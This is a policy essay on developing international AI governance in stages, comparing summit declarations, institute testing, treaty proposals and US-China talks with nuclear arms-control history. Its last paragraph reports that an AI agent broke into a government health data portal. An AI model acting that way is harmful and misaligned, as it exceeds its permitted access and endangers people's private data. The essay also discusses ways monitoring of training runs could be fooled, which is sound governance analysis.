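The AI summit declarations have gained signatories but become less demanding. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration focused on safety. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a broader ministerial statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers in Seoul hoped to develop shared thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit, but the Paris declaration contained none. The United States and Britain refused to sign it.

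More than 80 countries, including the United States, signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). The declaration emphasises voluntary measures led by industry. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the American delegation rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. None of these declarations contained duties that a government could test, so none was a trial.

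In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI developers, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for it. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. This is a trial with published results, but the OECD does not verify what companies report about themselves.

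Joint testing by national AI institutes is much closer to the nuclear inspectors' field trials. Several governments set up such institutes after Bletchley and formed a network of them in November 2024. Its members have run the same tests on the same models and published the results. In one exercise, they tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. They also compared automated scoring with human judgement and reported where the automated scoring went wrong. A country with a small institute can reuse these methods, and physical laboratory limits matter less than they did for uranium samples. But the exercises test measurement methods rather than a regime, because no international rule yet depends on the results.

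In September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of frontier AI that 22 leaders endorsed, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. According to Hindustan Times (2026), the leaders want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want United Nations members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems pass certain thresholds.

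The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The call sets no thresholds and creates no testing scheme, so it is only an early commitment. Its signatories are the kind of willing states that Downs and colleagues imagined as founders, but most frontier developers are based elsewhere. The signatories could test incident reporting among their own regulators and set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but they could not inspect an American or Chinese laboratory without that government's consent. In 2026, some of the same governments also joined the G20's unanimous endorsement of non-binding principles that favour light regulation and advise against new agencies, so endorsing a declaration evidently commits a government to little.

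### How short the record is

| | In use since | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing by AI institutes | November 2024 | Trial with published results |
| OECD reporting framework | February 2025 | Trial with published but unverified answers |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary trial; many frameworks public, no common check on conduct |
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Law in use, but full reports confidential |
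| California's S.B. 53 | January 2026 | Law in use; first incident summary due from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet | Law awaiting its start date |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Early commitment |
| Council of Europe convention | Not yet | Early commitment; one ratification |
| Summit declarations | November 2023 | Early commitments |
| Call by 22 leaders | September 2026 | Early commitment |

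It is far too early to judge durability. The oldest item is three years old, and the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models for only four months. The largest gap in the 1972 nuclear inspection rules took almost twenty years to become known, and no country left the Mine Ban Treaty in its first 26 years.

American state AI laws may be the first to face a serious test, from federal efforts to override them that have little to do with how well they work. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws before dropping it. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal law that would override those it considers cumbersome. CSIS argues that Congress should instead build on what the states have tried. If Congress adopted California's main duties nationwide,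 they would survive even if the state law disappeared.

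## Is there time to develop international AI rules in stages?

Governments have so far developed AI rules gradually, and several proposals recommend continuing this way. Some researchers argue instead that governments should agree on strict limits now, because AI may become too dangerous before later rules are in place. The two sides disagree mainly about how much time is left and whether the world could recover from a mistake.

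### Three proposals for gradual growth

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses the growth of nuclear inspections as a model for two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the largest models and check that countries apply them. National AI institutes would begin by testing new models and sharing their methods. Governments would turn these methods into common standards at the AI summits, then monitor compliance, and eventually let the agency inspect data centres.

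A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to take part. Its members would first register advanced AI chips, and later audit who holds them and require security features in the chips. In the last phase, they would refuse to sell the chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards. This could be a strong incentive because very few companies can make such chips and stockpiles soon become outdated.

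Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, and that building these institutions could take years or decades. The plan also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. Since 2024, the institutes have run joint tests, but the summits have not produced common standards. Progress has therefore stalled roughly at the point where governments would have to make commitments rather than share information.

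In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention but worry about how long protocols take. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the first protocol to the biodiversity convention entered into force ten years after its parent. The Montreal Protocol was a rare exception, entering into force only four months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas therefore suggest a hybrid, with detailed duties and immediate checks where governments already agree and vaguer commitments elsewhere. The convention would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. Deadlines can get governments to negotiate without ensuring that they agree, as the missed Seoul target for shared risk thresholds showed.

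Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps* recommends much smaller steps, mostly updates to existing rules for particular industries. Its main example is a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. A specialist forum took up the subject in 2018 and approved the regulation in 2020. Japan and South Korea soon adopted it, although neither belongs to the European commission that hosts the forum.

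Both countries had already joined the forum's agreement on vehicle rules, which makes the example less impressive. Regulators also had an obvious point of control, since manufacturers need approval to sell a car. But a general-purpose model that can break into computers belongs to no single industry, so regulators could update the rules for cars, banks and hospitals and still leave nobody responsible for the model.

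### The case for a strict agreement now

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades.

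The treaty would ban training that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's law applies. Training above $10^{22}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better training methods. They could use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force against a country that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

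Scher and colleagues give several reasons not to start with a looser limit and tighten it later. Nobody can reliably predict how much training will make a model dangerous, so governments might not notice the danger in time. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Delay also puts more chips into circulation and gives governments time to build secret data centres.

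These are good arguments for an early limit if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe, but they are less useful for getting one adopted. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, so they sketch a path towards the treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

| Stage | United States and China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, begin tracking chips | Join early discussions; some share information |
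| 2 | Set up secure channels, exchange yearly confidential reports, give notice of large training runs | Make voluntary reports in a standard format |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used | Make safety commitments and invest in shared research |
| 4 | Put the full treaty into effect | Join the treaty, with worldwide membership as the aim |
| 5 and 6 | Solve the safety problems, then develop superintelligence | Take part in both |

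The scenario gives no dates, and its limits on training begin only in stage 4, so developers could continue at full speed through the first three stages. The researchers' own path may therefore be too slow if governments have as little time as Scher and colleagues fear. If governments have time for three preparatory stages, the case against gradual development is weaker.

### Slow talks and fast models

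The United Nations began discussing cybersecurity as a matter of international security in 1998. Its first group of government experts met in 2004, and in 2015 a later group produced 11 voluntary norms, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. One norm was that states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure. The next group deadlocked, and talks split into American-backed and Russian-backed tracks. During these years of discussion, cyber operations hit power grids, nuclear facilities and election systems, as Stanford FSI points out.

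Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, have been even slower. Governments discussed these weapons for 13 years before deciding in November 2026 to draft rules. The drafters have two years, and governments have not settled whether the rules will be binding.

AI changes a lot in much less time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, was about 5 percent in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version.

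Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to danger, but falling training requirements directly weaken any rule based on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train. If the trend continues, a developer could reproduce that ability after $t$ years with

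$$\frac{10^{26}}{3^t} \text{ operations}$$

| If rules take as long as | Years | Operations then needed |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle cybersecurity regulation | 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Cyber norms, from the first expert group to the 2015 report | 11 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Autonomous weapons talks, up to the decision to draft rules | 13 | $6.3 \times 10^{19}$ |

After 11 years, a developer with 16 H100 chips, the largest set that the strict treaty would leave unmonitored, could train the model in about ten hours. Before then, the trend may well slow, and defences against a known danger can improve. Even so, a sensible threshold could become useless before talks end.

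This objection also applies to a strict early treaty, because governments would have to negotiate that too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a nearly complete regime, took about 24 years to negotiate. The cyber and autonomous weapons talks, whether or not they proceeded in stages, were slow largely because governments sought consensus among rivals. The vehicle regulation took about two years, as did the step from the ozone convention to the Montreal Protocol, so working in stages is not necessarily slow. But an agreement to limit frontier AI would need the consent of military rivals, so the slow talks are the closer precedent.

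### Acting before the harm is clear

Villalobos and Maas connect the timing problem to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can still change its course fairly easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and people depend on it, so its course is much harder to change.

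Given this uncertainty, Villalobos and Maas would leave the details to later protocols, because a hurried treaty could lock in bad rules for decades. Scher and colleagues would instead start with a strict limit and relax it once researchers know more.

Two people could agree on every detail of treaty design and still disagree about whether to adopt a strict limit now or wait, because they estimate the danger differently. Suppose the limit would lose the world 10 units of benefits over five years, and waiting carries a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from waiting is 20 units, so the limit is the better choice. If the chance of disaster is only 0.5 percent, the expected harm is 5 units, and waiting is better.

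Waiting also lets governments learn what works, a benefit the calculation leaves out. They can use those lessons only if the first serious failure leaves them able to correct it. Most of the regimes that grew through revision had that chance. Iraq's secret nuclear programme, for instance, embarrassed the inspectors but did not destroy their system, which they later repaired.

### Ways to shorten the stages

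Governments could agree now on duties that take effect only when a model crosses a threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind, with suggested thresholds ranging from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations. Scholefield and colleagues regard computing power as a first filter, to be followed by tests of what the model can do. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what governments care about, but tests for those abilities are still immature. Small changes to the prompts can alter the results, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

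A test can also exaggerate the danger, since a model that answers biology questions well may be little help to someone trying to make a weapon. One suggestion in the review is a controlled trial of whether non-experts could actually do it. Institutes would also need to show that they get the same results from the same model. Even a fairly good test could fail quite often. If it misses one dangerous model in ten, and companies build five, the chance that at least one gets through is

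$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

assuming the errors are independent.

Scholefield and colleagues then propose a conditional treaty. Governments would promise to pause development of any model that their AI institutes judge unacceptably risky. A government that doubts the danger can sign this more easily than an outright ban, because it expects never to have to pause anything.

The weak point is who judges. Companies' most sensitive information might be available only to their own country's institute, so an American institute might have to halt an American company while its Chinese rival continued. Governments could rehearse by giving several institutes the same set of models, some with a dangerous ability deliberately hidden in them, and comparing the verdicts. This would test the institutes' skill, but not whether a government would act on a verdict that cost its leading company billions of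 dollars.

Updating technical rules faster would help them keep up as training requirements fall. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could change definitions and methods without a formal amendment. The treaty's executive council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could veto the changes. This would be quicker than ratification, but either country could block an update that hurt it. Members of the ozone regime, by contrast, can be bound by a vote they lose.

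A formula might avoid the veto. If it lowered the threshold threefold each year, a limit of $10^{24}$ operations would fall to $10^{22}$ in a little over four years. Governments would first need to check that experts can measure the trend each year. They would also need a way to handle sudden jumps. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by one estimate cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. A falling threshold would also cover smaller and smaller developers, and eventually people with ordinary computers.

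Belfield, by contrast, expects thresholds to rise so that they cover only a few leading models. Before automating changes to a threshold, governments would have to decide whether it should fall to keep covering models that pose a fixed level of danger, or rise to cover only the leading companies' models.

The remaining shortcut is to prepare for a crisis. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that a disaster may finally make cooperation possible. Officials could draft treaties in advance and leave the provisions on enforcement and limits to national sovereignty until leaders were ready to approve them. Wilkinson and colleagues also suggest procedures that need no new consensus, such as extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by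 AI.

The repairs to nuclear inspections after the Gulf War support this idea, but an earlier episode counts against it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how leaders seriously considered placing nuclear technology under international control in the years around the first atomic bombs. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed despite the shock of the bombs and a prepared text, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve America's lead.

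Draft rules that postpone enforcement would leave governments to settle the hardest question during a crisis, the worst time to do it. Governments could at least use drills to find out whether officials can reach one another and agree on what caused a simulated accident. If Scher and colleagues are right, though, the first crisis could come too late for any plan to help.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

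Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Common objections to the comparison are that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead its development, and that governments disagree about the risks. Hatz still defends it, because a policy that worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI is a useful warning. This seems right, as long as nobody treats the growth of nuclear inspections as evidence that AI inspections will grow the same way.

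Large data centres are fairly easy to find, since satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. The chip supply chain also helps. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Inspectors who find the chips still won't know what they are being used for. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100 chips could pass the proposed limit of $10^{24}$ operations in under three hours. Occasional visits, like those nuclear inspectors made to small reactors, would miss a run that short. Inspectors would need constant monitoring that can distinguish training a new model from running an old one, and the two governments would have to test that equipment against people trying to fool it. Inspectors might also fail to find smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think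 that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China this way.

Countries that stay out of an agreement can undo the benefits of some rules but not others. Countries that share reports of AI accidents learn from them even if others don't join. But if they limit what their own companies may build, a company elsewhere can build it instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, might gain a couple of years.

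Published models make this worse. Once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them, which isn't possible with uranium. According to The Indian Express, applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese models of this kind. A chip agreement without China could put pressure on many smaller countries but would leave out the country most able to supply an alternative.

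A trial among willing states can show that a monitoring device works or that a reporting form makes sense, but it provides very little evidence about rivals, because willing states have no reason to hide anything from one another. They could learn more by assigning one team to conceal a training run and another to find it. Still, admitting states one at a time is poorly suited to security agreements, and the most informative trial, between the United States and China, would also be the hardest to arrange. One study in Hatz's review found that cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology required a lot of trust, since each side risked revealing sensitive information.

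### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, while China complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Slovak news report *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia* (Pravda).

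In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The channel resembles part of stage 2 in the scenario by Scher and colleagues, although the two countries have not announced the stage 1 promise about cyberattacks.

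An AI incident channel between the US and China depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked who would answer at each end and whether "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

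The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, days after the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer and says AI should remain under human control.

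Over two years, the shared language widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, at least in the American account. Neither statement came with a way to check it. At this pace, strict limits on training look unachievable in the next few years, whatever their merits. An agreement to notify each other of accidents is more realistic because neither country would have to slow down and each has a reason to want it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was an attack, and Washington would have to decide how much to reveal about the model. The first such notification would test cooperation between rivals better than more trials among allies would.
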